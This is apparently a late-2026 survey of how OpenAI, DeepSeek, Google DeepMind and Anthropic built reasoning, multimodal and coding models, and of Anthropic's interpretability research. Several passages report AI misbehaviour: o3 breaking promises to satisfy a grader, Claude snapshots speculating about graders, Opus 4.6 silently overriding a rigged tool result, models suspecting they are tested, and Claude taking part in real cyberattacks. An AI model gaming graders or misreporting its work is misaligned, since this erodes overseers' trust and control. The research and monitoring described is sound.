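Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model writes four answers, and the checker gives a score of 1 to the correct total, 210, and 0 to anything else.

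| Chain of thought | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the numbers one by one but skips 13 | 197 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Calculates 20 × 20 / 2 | 200 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Calculates 20 × 20 / 2, tests the method on 1 + 2 + 3, gets 4.5 instead of 6, and switches to 20 × 21 / 2 | 210 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Guesses | 200 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. If three of the four answers had been correct, each would have received only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A success on a problem the model usually fails therefore has a larger effect. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model solves some of the time.

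Training then adjusts the model's parameters to increase the average of this quantity over the group:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the updated model's probability of writing answer i, divided by the model's probability of writing it when the answer was generated. The clip function keeps ρᵢ between the two limits. For a good answer, the quantity grows with ρᵢ only until ρᵢ reaches 1 + ε. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so this limit applied only once an answer had become 11 times as likely. A small penalty also helps keep the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

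The advantage applies to the whole chain, so in the example, training reinforces both the third answer's false start and the test that exposed it. Training comes to favor the test only across many samples, since the test is associated with a higher success rate and the false start is not. Even then, training can amplify traits that the reward does not target, as *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in experiments with GRPO.

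GRPO also suits a company with few chips. PPO, which most developers used before, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek checked answers with simple rules rather than a neural network, because models had learned to exploit such a network's mistakes during long training runs.

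### More computation from the same network

Apart from attention, a transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. DeepSeek V3, on which R1 is based, has 37 billion active parameters and so needs about 74 billion operations per token. A 10-token answer takes about 740 billion operations. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to about 740 trillion, or 1,000 times as much, using the same layers.

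The chain also allows more consecutive steps. Without one, V3 can use only its 61 layers of processing before it writes the first token of its answer. Each token in a chain goes back into the model as input, so later tokens can build on earlier results. With 10,000 tokens, the model can pass its work through 610,000 layers in total. That is why a chain of thought helps with long multiplication, where each step needs the result of the one before.

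Kaiser points out that this gives up part of the transformer's original advantage over recurrent networks, because the model has to write the chain one token at a time. Long chains also enlarge the KV cache. At 65,536 tokens, the most that DeepSeek allowed in training, V3's compressed cache takes up 4.6 GB, while the standard 80-layer example's would take up 21 GB. The first reasoning models kept the same architecture, but they gave labs a stronger reason to look for more efficient attention.

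### What o1 and R1-Zero gained

OpenAI plotted o1's AIME score against computation and found that it rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. The computation axes are logarithmic, so each gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation again. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score from 74% to 83% but used 64 times the computation. Choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

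The gains were largest where answers are easy to check. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o 50.6%. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview, the version OpenAI released in September, for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

DeepSeek's experiment isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better, because the starting point is public. DeepSeek took the pretrained version of V3 and applied GRPO without first showing the model any examples of good reasoning. At each step the resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it gave the most common of 16 answers. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and the score jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled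 the maximum length. R1-Zero also began to correct its earlier reasoning, as OpenAI's model had done.

It is less clear how much of this ability was new. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3 had seen a lot of mathematics and code in pretraining, including worked reasoning, and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds in controlled experiments that reinforcement learning both selects strategies present in the pretraining data, matching different strategies to different problems, and improves them. Improvement sometimes contributes less than selection. OpenAI's reasoning models thus depended on the common recipe, and any lab with a good pretrained model already had much of what it needed to build its own.

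R1-Zero was not ready for the public because it mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought and was weak at ordinary conversation. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3 on thousands of readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly better than R1-Zero. On ArenaHard, which tests responses to general requests, R1 scored 92.3, compared with 53.6 for R1-Zero.

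### How rivals caught up

The table lists the first reasoning models from OpenAI's main rivals.

| Release | Company and model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI, o1-preview | – |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | 130 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI, Grok 3 | 158 |
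| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

The first two rival models were previews, but R1 matched o1 on several tests. Against the scores OpenAI had announced for o1 in September, R1 was ahead on AIME (79.8% to 74.4%), level on the broad exam MMLU (90.8%) and behind on GPQA (71.5% to 77.3%). OpenAI had released the full version of o1 on 5 December, only 46 days before R1.

DeepSeek was not as fast as the 130 days between o1 and R1 suggest, because it had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. If press reports about Q* were right, OpenAI had an early version of the method by November 2023, and keeping it secret helped give OpenAI a lead of about 14 months over R1.

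Once a lab knew what to do, training a model to reason took relatively little computing power. DeepSeek reported that the training that turned V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 itself had taken. McGrew says that at OpenAI a new round of pretraining occupies a whole data centre for months, and a large improvement has to wait for a bigger data centre, but the lab can improve an existing model's reasoning within six months.

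#### Hints, rediscovery and copied outputs

OpenAI's announcement indicated that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought works and keeps working with more computation, so rivals could invest in the idea with much less risk than OpenAI had taken. The announcement did not explain the algorithm, problems or rewards used in training. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chains of thought, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Brown told Sequoia Capital that sharing the raw chains would carry risks similar to sharing a model's weights.

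DeepSeek appears to have worked out the method largely for itself. It developed its own algorithm, GRPO, and R1-Zero learned from checked answers without examples of anyone else's reasoning. DeepSeek also tried scoring individual steps and searching through a tree of possible continuations, but gave up both. It would hardly have needed to try them if it had a copy of OpenAI's method.

R1 may still have benefited from OpenAI's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not include them on purpose. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had deliberately trained on its models' outputs, but it did not publish that evidence. Such answers could have made V3 a better starting point for R1, but they could not have included o1's full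 reasoning, which OpenAI kept hidden.

Much less is known about the other three companies, because none has published its algorithm in comparable detail. Google could build on its own research on chains of thought and game-playing programs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where, according to McGrew, researchers were already beginning to experiment in 2020 with giving models more computation per answer. After R1, other developers no longer needed OpenAI's hints, because DeepSeek had published the algorithm and they could train on R1's chains of thought, which it showed in full. DeepSeek itself used R1's outputs to teach smaller models to reason.

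### OpenAI's position in late 2026

OpenAI's next big step was to let the model use tools, such as web search, while reasoning. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that the team had wanted this while training o1 but didn't get it working until o3, in April 2025. Kaiser illustrates the benefit with zoo opening hours. A model without tools has to memorise the hours of every zoo, while one with tools can learn a single procedure for looking them up. Combining reasoning with tool use led to agents, which carry out long tasks with many such steps.

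By late 2026 the other leading labs have all of this too. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro all learned to reason through reinforcement learning. In Moonshot's comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of command-line agents, GPT-6 Astra scored below both Claude Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In mathematics, where o1 first stood out, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all used their models to prove new results this year.

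Having reasoning models therefore no longer sets OpenAI apart, though the company may still have better versions of the method. McGrew said in 2025 that people outside frontier labs could no longer see the newer refinements. If so, they can judge those refinements only by how well the models perform, and by that measure OpenAI is one of several leaders.

OpenAI's research leaders have described a more ambitious goal, an automated researcher that would come up with new ideas (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*). Kaiser thinks the main technical obstacle is that reinforcement learning still needs answers that a program can check, such as a proof or a piece of code. A program can't check a joke or the choice of a promising research question in the same way. Kaiser also wants models to reason in parallel instead of one token at a time. A lab that solved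 either problem could take the lead, though o1's history suggests that rivals would start to catch up within months of the release.

### A shared side effect

Labs that train models this way also risk teaching them to seek a high grade instead of serving the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% if they described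 one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's behavior had come to depend much more on what it had been told the grader rewards. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it, so it may not be universal. But Højmark and colleagues also point to early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which speculated about what a grader would check. They expect further reinforcement learning to strengthen the tendency, because working out what the grader rewards scores well in many environments. To test such arguments quantitatively, Teun van der Weij and colleagues, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), introduce a mathematical framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common.

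## Google DeepMind: images, video, long inputs and its own chips

OpenAI's lead in reasoning lasted only months, because rivals could develop similar training once they knew it worked. Google DeepMind has specialised in taking in images, sound and video and in working with very long inputs, two abilities that look harder to copy. Few companies were better placed to develop either, since Google designs its own chips, owns YouTube and employs large research groups in games and robotics.

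### How one transformer takes in images and sound

Attention works the same way whether a vector represents a word or part of a picture. In 2020 Google researchers published the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 196 patches. Each pixel has red, green and blue values, so a patch consists of 768 numbers. A learned matrix converts these into a vector the same length as a word's vector, and the transformer then processes the patch like any other token. If a prompt contains a photograph of a bridge and the word "cracks", the word's query can match the keys of the patches that show cracks.

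Gemini uses 32 tokens for each second of audio, so at 16,000 samples per second each token covers 500 samples. It treats video as a series of still images, one per second by default, together with the soundtrack.

The cheaper way to build such a model is to attach a vision encoder to a finished language model. The encoder is a separate, already trained network, which often learned by matching images with their captions. The developer then trains a small connecting network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, combined existing networks this way. The method can lose information. Few captions give the number of mugs on a table, so an encoder trained on captions may produce nearly the same vectors for four mugs as for five, and the language model can't recover the difference.

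In native multimodal training, the model learns from text, images, audio and video together during pretraining. If it predicts the wrong word because it misread an image, the training signal can pass back through the transformer and adjust the layers that process the pixels. A natively multimodal model can still have encoders. El Abd and colleagues call the whole Gemma 4 family natively multimodal, although only the 12-billion-parameter version has no encoders. The first Gemini received sound as features from an existing Google speech model.

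### What Google discloses about Gemini

| Model | Published architecture | Longest input in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 (December 2023) | Transformer with multi-query attention | 32,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Mixture-of-experts transformer | 1 million, later 2 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Mixture-of-experts transformer, native text, image and audio input | 1 million |
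| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | The same, with unnamed improvements | 1 million |

Google was most specific about attention in its report on the first Gemini, which mentions multi-query attention. In this method, which Noam Shazeer invented at Google in 2019, all the query heads in a layer share a single set of keys and values. In the standard 80-layer example, this would shrink the cache for a million tokens from 328 GB to 41 GB. Google credited Gemini 1.5's long inputs partly to architectural changes it did not describe, so outsiders don't know how it reached a million tokens.

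Like the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) refer to older cards for the architecture. The company's product page for Gemini 4 lists dozens of benchmark results but doesn't describe the architecture. Given its predecessors, Gemini 4 is very probably a mixture-of-experts transformer too.

### From 32,000 tokens to a million

Processing video requires long inputs. Each second of video takes 290 tokens, 258 for one frame and 32 for the sound, so an hour takes just over a million. Google later trained Gemini 2.5 to use 66 tokens per frame, which fits nearly three hours of video into the same number of tokens.

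When Gemini 1.5 Pro came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo accepted 128,000 tokens and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 accepted 200,000. Google tested its model by hiding a sentence with a "magic number" in a long text and asking for the number. The model found it more than 99% of the time, even in texts of 10 million tokens. It also answered questions about a 45-minute silent film, which took up 684,000 tokens, almost as many as *Les Misérables*. In another test, the model received a grammar, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. It then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

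The hidden sentence was easy to find because nothing else in the text resembled it. In a harder test, MRCR, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must repeat its answer to a particular one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.0% with inputs averaging 128,000 tokens and 16.4% at a million, according to Google DeepMind. Vellum's *Google Gemini 3 Benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.0% at the shorter length and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.9 points at the longer one, which puts it at about 26%. So for almost two years after Google first offered million-token inputs, its models could not use them reliably for tasks of this kind.

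Rivals have matched the million-token limit. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted a million tokens in April 2025, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 do so today. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists the same limit for Google's newer model, half of what Gemini 1.5 Pro eventually accepted.

### Chips, data and research groups

In its report on the first version of Gemini, Google explained that it had changed the architecture partly to make the model run efficiently on Google's own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

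TPUs may have helped Google with long inputs, but this is only an inference. The cache for a million tokens may not fit on one chip, in which case several chips have to share it and exchange data quickly. Google connects thousands of TPUs directly in pods, while the fastest links between Nvidia's chips in early 2024 typically joined the eight chips in one server. Pods would have made it easier to spread a long text over many chips. But TPUs can't have been essential, because DeepSeek and Moonshot reached a million tokens without them by shrinking the cache.

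The value of Google's data is also partly a guess. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists video, audio and data from users of Google products among the training material, but it names neither YouTube nor Search. YouTube would be an obvious source of video with matching speech, and Google may well use it more freely than its competitors can. The commercial need is easier to see, because Google DeepMind's index *Model cards* includes separate models for images, video, music, speech and robots. A company selling all of these would probably want one base model that understands every medium, though this doesn't prove that the products determined the research.

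Google DeepMind (2026) built Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model that reasons about physical tasks, on Gemini 3.5 Flash and trained it on the same data plus extra examples of such tasks. The robotics model therefore gets its architecture from the language model.

The company's research on simulated worlds began more independently. Genie, published in 2024, learned to generate playable worlds from 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. The videos did not record which buttons the players pressed, so Genie had to infer the actions. One part of the network compares successive frames and assigns one of eight codes to the change between them. Another part predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Because the code is the only information this second part gets about the player's choice, training makes the codes correspond to actions such as jumping or moving left.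 A user can then play by choosing codes. By August 2025, Genie 3 could generate a world from a written description at 24 frames per second and keep it consistent for a few minutes.

The first Genie used transformers throughout, so this line of research changed what the network predicts more than how it works. Google has also connected this research to Gemini by testing SIMA 2, a game-playing agent with a Gemini model at its core, in worlds made by Genie 3. It is plausible that the simulated worlds have also made Gemini better at understanding video, but this is undocumented.

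### Whether Google is ahead

Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, arrived in September, after Google had gone a long time without a new top model. Google compares a later version, Neon, with GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The first four rows below come from the product page, and the last comes from a Google benchmark discussed later.

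| Test | Gemini 4 Neon | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long inputs (GraphWalks, 256,000 to 1 million tokens) | 95.2 | 80.1 | 66.8 |
| Long videos (LVBench) | 89.0 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Work with drawings and scans (MKA) | 56.5 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| Charts (Chartography) | 73.5 | 75.1 | 66.3 |
| Simple visual questions, right every time (Humanity's First Exam) | 77.3 | 81.7 | 51.5 |

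The clearest lead is on GraphWalks. The prompt lists the connections in a large network, such as A to B and B to C, and the model must return every point at a given distance from a starting point. Each connection it finds determines what to look for next, so it can't just search for one conspicuous sentence. Gemini 4 Carbon scores slightly higher still, at 96.2.

Google chose the tests and left out GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, its rivals' strongest models. It also hasn't always led on long inputs. In DeepSeek's tests from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by more than 16 points on both tasks with million-token inputs. Google is ahead on this kind of search through a long text, but another model could win a different long-input test.

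Google has little or no advantage on images. In November 2025, Vellum put Gemini 3 Pro at 81.0% on MMMU-Pro, a set of illustrated questions from 30 academic subjects, five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* gives both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon 89%. Google leads by less than four points on MKA, a test Google DeepMind developed.

#### Humanity's First Exam

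Academic questions test knowledge as well as vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The main measure is an estimate of how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

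GPT-6.2 Astra answers 97.8% of single questions correctly and completes 92.4% of the families. If its errors fell at random, it would complete only about 70% (0.978¹⁶), but they cluster on a few questions. Neon completes 85.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%. On the visual families alone, Astra leads Neon by 90.2% to 77.3%. There are only 51 of these families, so Sol's smaller lead over Neon in the table could easily be due to chance.

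Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models tested, partly because 58% of the questions include an image. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), and more than half of the counting errors were off by one. An AI model, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned these labels, and a second model's labels gave nearly the same share for perception.

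Longer reasoning hardly helps with such errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its score on mathematical and rule-following families fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual ones fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A likely reason is that a chain of thought can combine what the model has already extracted from an image but can't restore a detail the model failed to represent. This suggests better perception will have to come from training or architecture. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a similar weakness using 2,876 visual questions people can solve. Even with three attempts at each, the best of eight models solved only 65.6%.

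The way Kelly and colleagues selected their questions may have put Google at a disadvantage. They kept a question only if at least one model on a panel got it wrong, and the panel for the original questions had two Gemini models, two Claude models and one from OpenAI. The test was therefore more likely to include questions that exposed weaknesses specific to Gemini or Claude than weaknesses specific to OpenAI's models. That may explain some of Astra's lead, but a strong Google advantage in vision should still have shown up in Google's own test.

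### Griffin and Titans

Google has also worked on replacements for full attention. Griffin, which Google DeepMind published in February 2024, alternates two recurrent layers with one attention layer that sees only the last 1,024 tokens. The recurrent layers update their memory h from the current input x by this rule:

hₜ = aₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + √(1 − aₜ²) ⊙ (iₜ ⊙ xₜ)

The gates a and i work much like the LSTM's forget and input gates, but they depend only on the layer's input, as in Kimi K3's linear layers. The square root keeps the memory's size stable. If a is 0.9, the layer scales new content by 0.44, because 0.9² + 0.44² is about 1.

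The Griffin team trained models with up to 14 billion parameters and found slightly lower loss than with a comparable transformer. But in a phone-book test, Griffin was nearly perfect only while the book fitted into its attention window. The project is also a documented example of TPUs affecting research on architectures. TPUs are built for large matrix multiplications, while Griffin's memory update works entry by entry and spends most of its time moving data. The team had to write special code for the update, which ran almost three times as fast as the standard version.

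Titans, from Google Research at the end of 2024, uses a small neural network as its memory and keeps training it while the model reads. For each token, the memory predicts the value from the key, and the layer adjusts the memory's parameters to reduce the error. If the memory is a single matrix, this is the delta rule that Moonshot uses in Kimi K3. In the example with the three ages, one training step on the error in Carl's age would make the same correction. A network with several layers can store more complicated relationships than a matrix. Titans also adds a gate for forgetting and momentum, which makes a surprising token strengthen the storage of the tokens after it.

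Its largest test model had 760 million parameters. Hope, a 2025 successor that updates different parts of its memory at different speeds, was tested at up to about 1.3 billion. Both did better than transformers of similar size in Google's experiments, but many gains seen in small models have disappeared in larger ones.

Google used Griffin in a public model, RecurrentGemma, which it released with 2 and later 9 billion parameters as part of its open-weight Gemma family. The main Gemma models since then have combined window layers with full attention rather than with recurrence. Google has also tried diffusion, which produces many tokens at once, in Gemini Diffusion and in an open model that NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* describes as built on Gemma 4. Google's published descriptions of Gemini, from 1.0 to 3 Pro, mention neither Griffin's recurrence nor a memory like that of Titans. Either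 could be among the unnamed improvements in Gemini 3 Pro, but there is no public evidence of this.

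## Anthropic: coding agents and the study of model internals

While Google's research extends to video, robots and simulated worlds, Anthropic sells one family of language models and the tools built around it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its strongest generally available model in November 2026, lists coding, long-running agents, scientific research, data analysis, finance and design as the main uses, but not image or video generation. The design entry does include animations and educational videos with sound, but Claude makes these by writing a program that draws them, so Anthropic doesn't need a separate video model.

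Claude can interpret images but does not generate them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only screenshots, while earlier versions had struggled even with extra tools. Leaving out image generation probably frees a lot of computing power for the models Anthropic does build.

Anthropic's research is broader than its products. The company has large groups working on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to Anthropic's *Alignment*, the alignment team tests models for dangerous behaviour and develops methods, training environments and datasets that make Claude helpful and honest. Part of Anthropic's safety research therefore goes directly into the product.

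### How a model learns to program

Anthropic has not published how it trains coding agents, but the usual method is to apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method used to train o1 and R1, to tasks that take many steps. Each task needs a training environment with a software project on an isolated machine, a description of the problem and tests that the model cannot see. Developers can build one from a project's history by restoring the code to its state before a past bug fix and keeping the tests that the fix had to pass.

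Suppose a billing program charges customers twice if they renew on 29 February. The model first writes a command, such as a search for "renew" in the project's files. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model then edits a file and runs the project's own tests. One fails, so it tries again. When it stops, the environment runs the hidden tests. The reward is 1 if the double charge is gone and everything else still works, and 0 otherwise. The transformer needs no new parts for this, because it receives a tool's output as tokens, like any other text.

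Long tasks require much more reliability at each step than short ones. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Agents can do better by testing their work as they go and undoing what fails, which this kind of training rewards.

However, the model learns only what the tests check. In the example, it might fix renewals on the website and leave the same fault in the mobile app. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is designed to catch such half-finished work. More than 20 open-source developers built its tasks from projects they maintain and wrote criteria for whether a change is correct, fits the existing code and fixes every instance of a bug. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Each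 task took a developer over 40 hours, so 100 tasks would take over 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A lab that wants training environments of this quality needs far more than 100.

Revenue from customers helps to pay for Anthropic's work on coding agents. In December 2025 the company said that Claude Code, its agent for programmers, was earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, six months after general release. Heavy use also shows where the model fails, for example when a programmer rejects an edit. But Anthropic can't freely train on everything its customers do. It keeps business traffic with its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse, and has promised not to train new models on that data. It therefore has to rely more on users who agree to share their conversations, on reports from customers and on its own engineers. OpenAI and Google can collect the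 same kinds of feedback, so the revenue and feedback from coding agents give Anthropic an advantage only as long as programmers prefer Claude.

### How large the coding lead is

In June 2026 Anthropic had a wide lead on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real tasks from public software projects. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3%, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows scores from Anthropic and Cognition on two harder tests in October and November.

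| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 28.6% | – |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 24.3% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | – |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 6.3 points on FrontierCode and 4.4 on FrontierSWE. These gaps are not directly comparable with the 22-point gap in June, because the tests differ, but OpenAI and Google seem to have caught up a good deal. Before Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic's best model led GPT-6 Astra by 2.7 points on FrontierCode 2.0, and the gap on the previous version of the test was only 1.3 points. Gemini 4 Carbon ran at medium effort, so its best score may be higher.

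The ranking also depends on the test. Fable 5.1 is 10 points behind GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Fable 5.1 ahead by 167 to 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several programming benchmarks.

The table has no score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second overall, behind Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first on a test covering 11 fields, from chip design to law, but calls it bad at software engineering. Anthropic therefore probably still led in programming at the end of November, but one new model from a rival could erase that lead. In Moonshot's test of command-line agents, the open-weight Kimi K3.1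 Pro was already within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic may have a cost advantage in long coding sessions. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same list price, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, but Anthropic charges $0.20 per million for cached text and OpenAI charges $0.40. If everything the model reads is cached, a typical session from those Chen and colleagues replayed would cost about $3.00 with Fable 5.2 and $4.85 with Astra. The saving disappears if Fable 5.2 needs more turns for the same job. Across its own tests, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's models usually gave the best results for a given cost per task.

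### Reading a model's activations

Interpretability researchers start from activations, the vectors that a transformer passes from layer to layer. A single number in these vectors rarely has a recognisable meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers. For years Anthropic's main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. One entry might stand for rabbits and another for rhyme. Researchers still have to work out what each entry means from the texts that activate it.

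Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary sentences. They make two copies of the model under study. The first, V, receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. The second, R, reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average error

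L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

so V learns to mention whatever R needs. Its reward is higher when the error is lower, and the researchers apply reinforcement learning much as DeepSeek did for R1.

Before training, V writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore start by fine-tuning both copies on summaries of text. After this step, the reconstruction captures 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raises this to 60 to 80%.

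A rhyme shows how they use the method. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymes. At the line break, before the model had written a word of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. That suggested a plan, but V could have been guessing from the carrot. To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. R turned the original and the edited description into vectors, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction in which to push the real activation:

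h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the intervention. The original second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and after the change the model wrote about "a ferocious mouse". With a large enough α, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, but it should not have given the researchers this much control over the rhyme if V's output were only a guess.

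The descriptions often contain false details. For the same poem, one quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Readers can catch such errors by checking the text, but errors about what the model is "thinking" are much harder to spot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specifics, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens.

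Computation is another limit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens. At 300 each, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating 3 million tokens. The Jacobian lens takes far less computation because it needs only one matrix per layer. It estimates how small changes in an activation would affect the model's later output, and uses these estimates to express concepts as individual words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting activations into clusters and discarding those that gave poor readings.

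### Better products or better safety

Interpretability has helped Anthropic find faults that users would notice. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions showed the model repeatedly representing the user as a non-native English speaker, long before it wrote a foreign word. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

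Another fault matters more for coding agents. Asked to solve a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that, and a separate method gave the same result. The model happened to be right, but an agent that trusted its own expectation over a failed test in the same way would deliver broken code.

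Most published uses concern safety. Companies test how a model behaves when it has a chance to do harm, and the results are less reliable if the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In another test, researchers gave a model a hidden motive and had an automated investigator look for it. The investigator identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the new tool, and in less than 3% without it.

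Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), team member Jack Lindsey describes a shift towards work that can help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its chain of thought may reveal less. Another reason is that Claude has misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems, and Anthropic wants to know why. Monitors based on new interpretability tools already run in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

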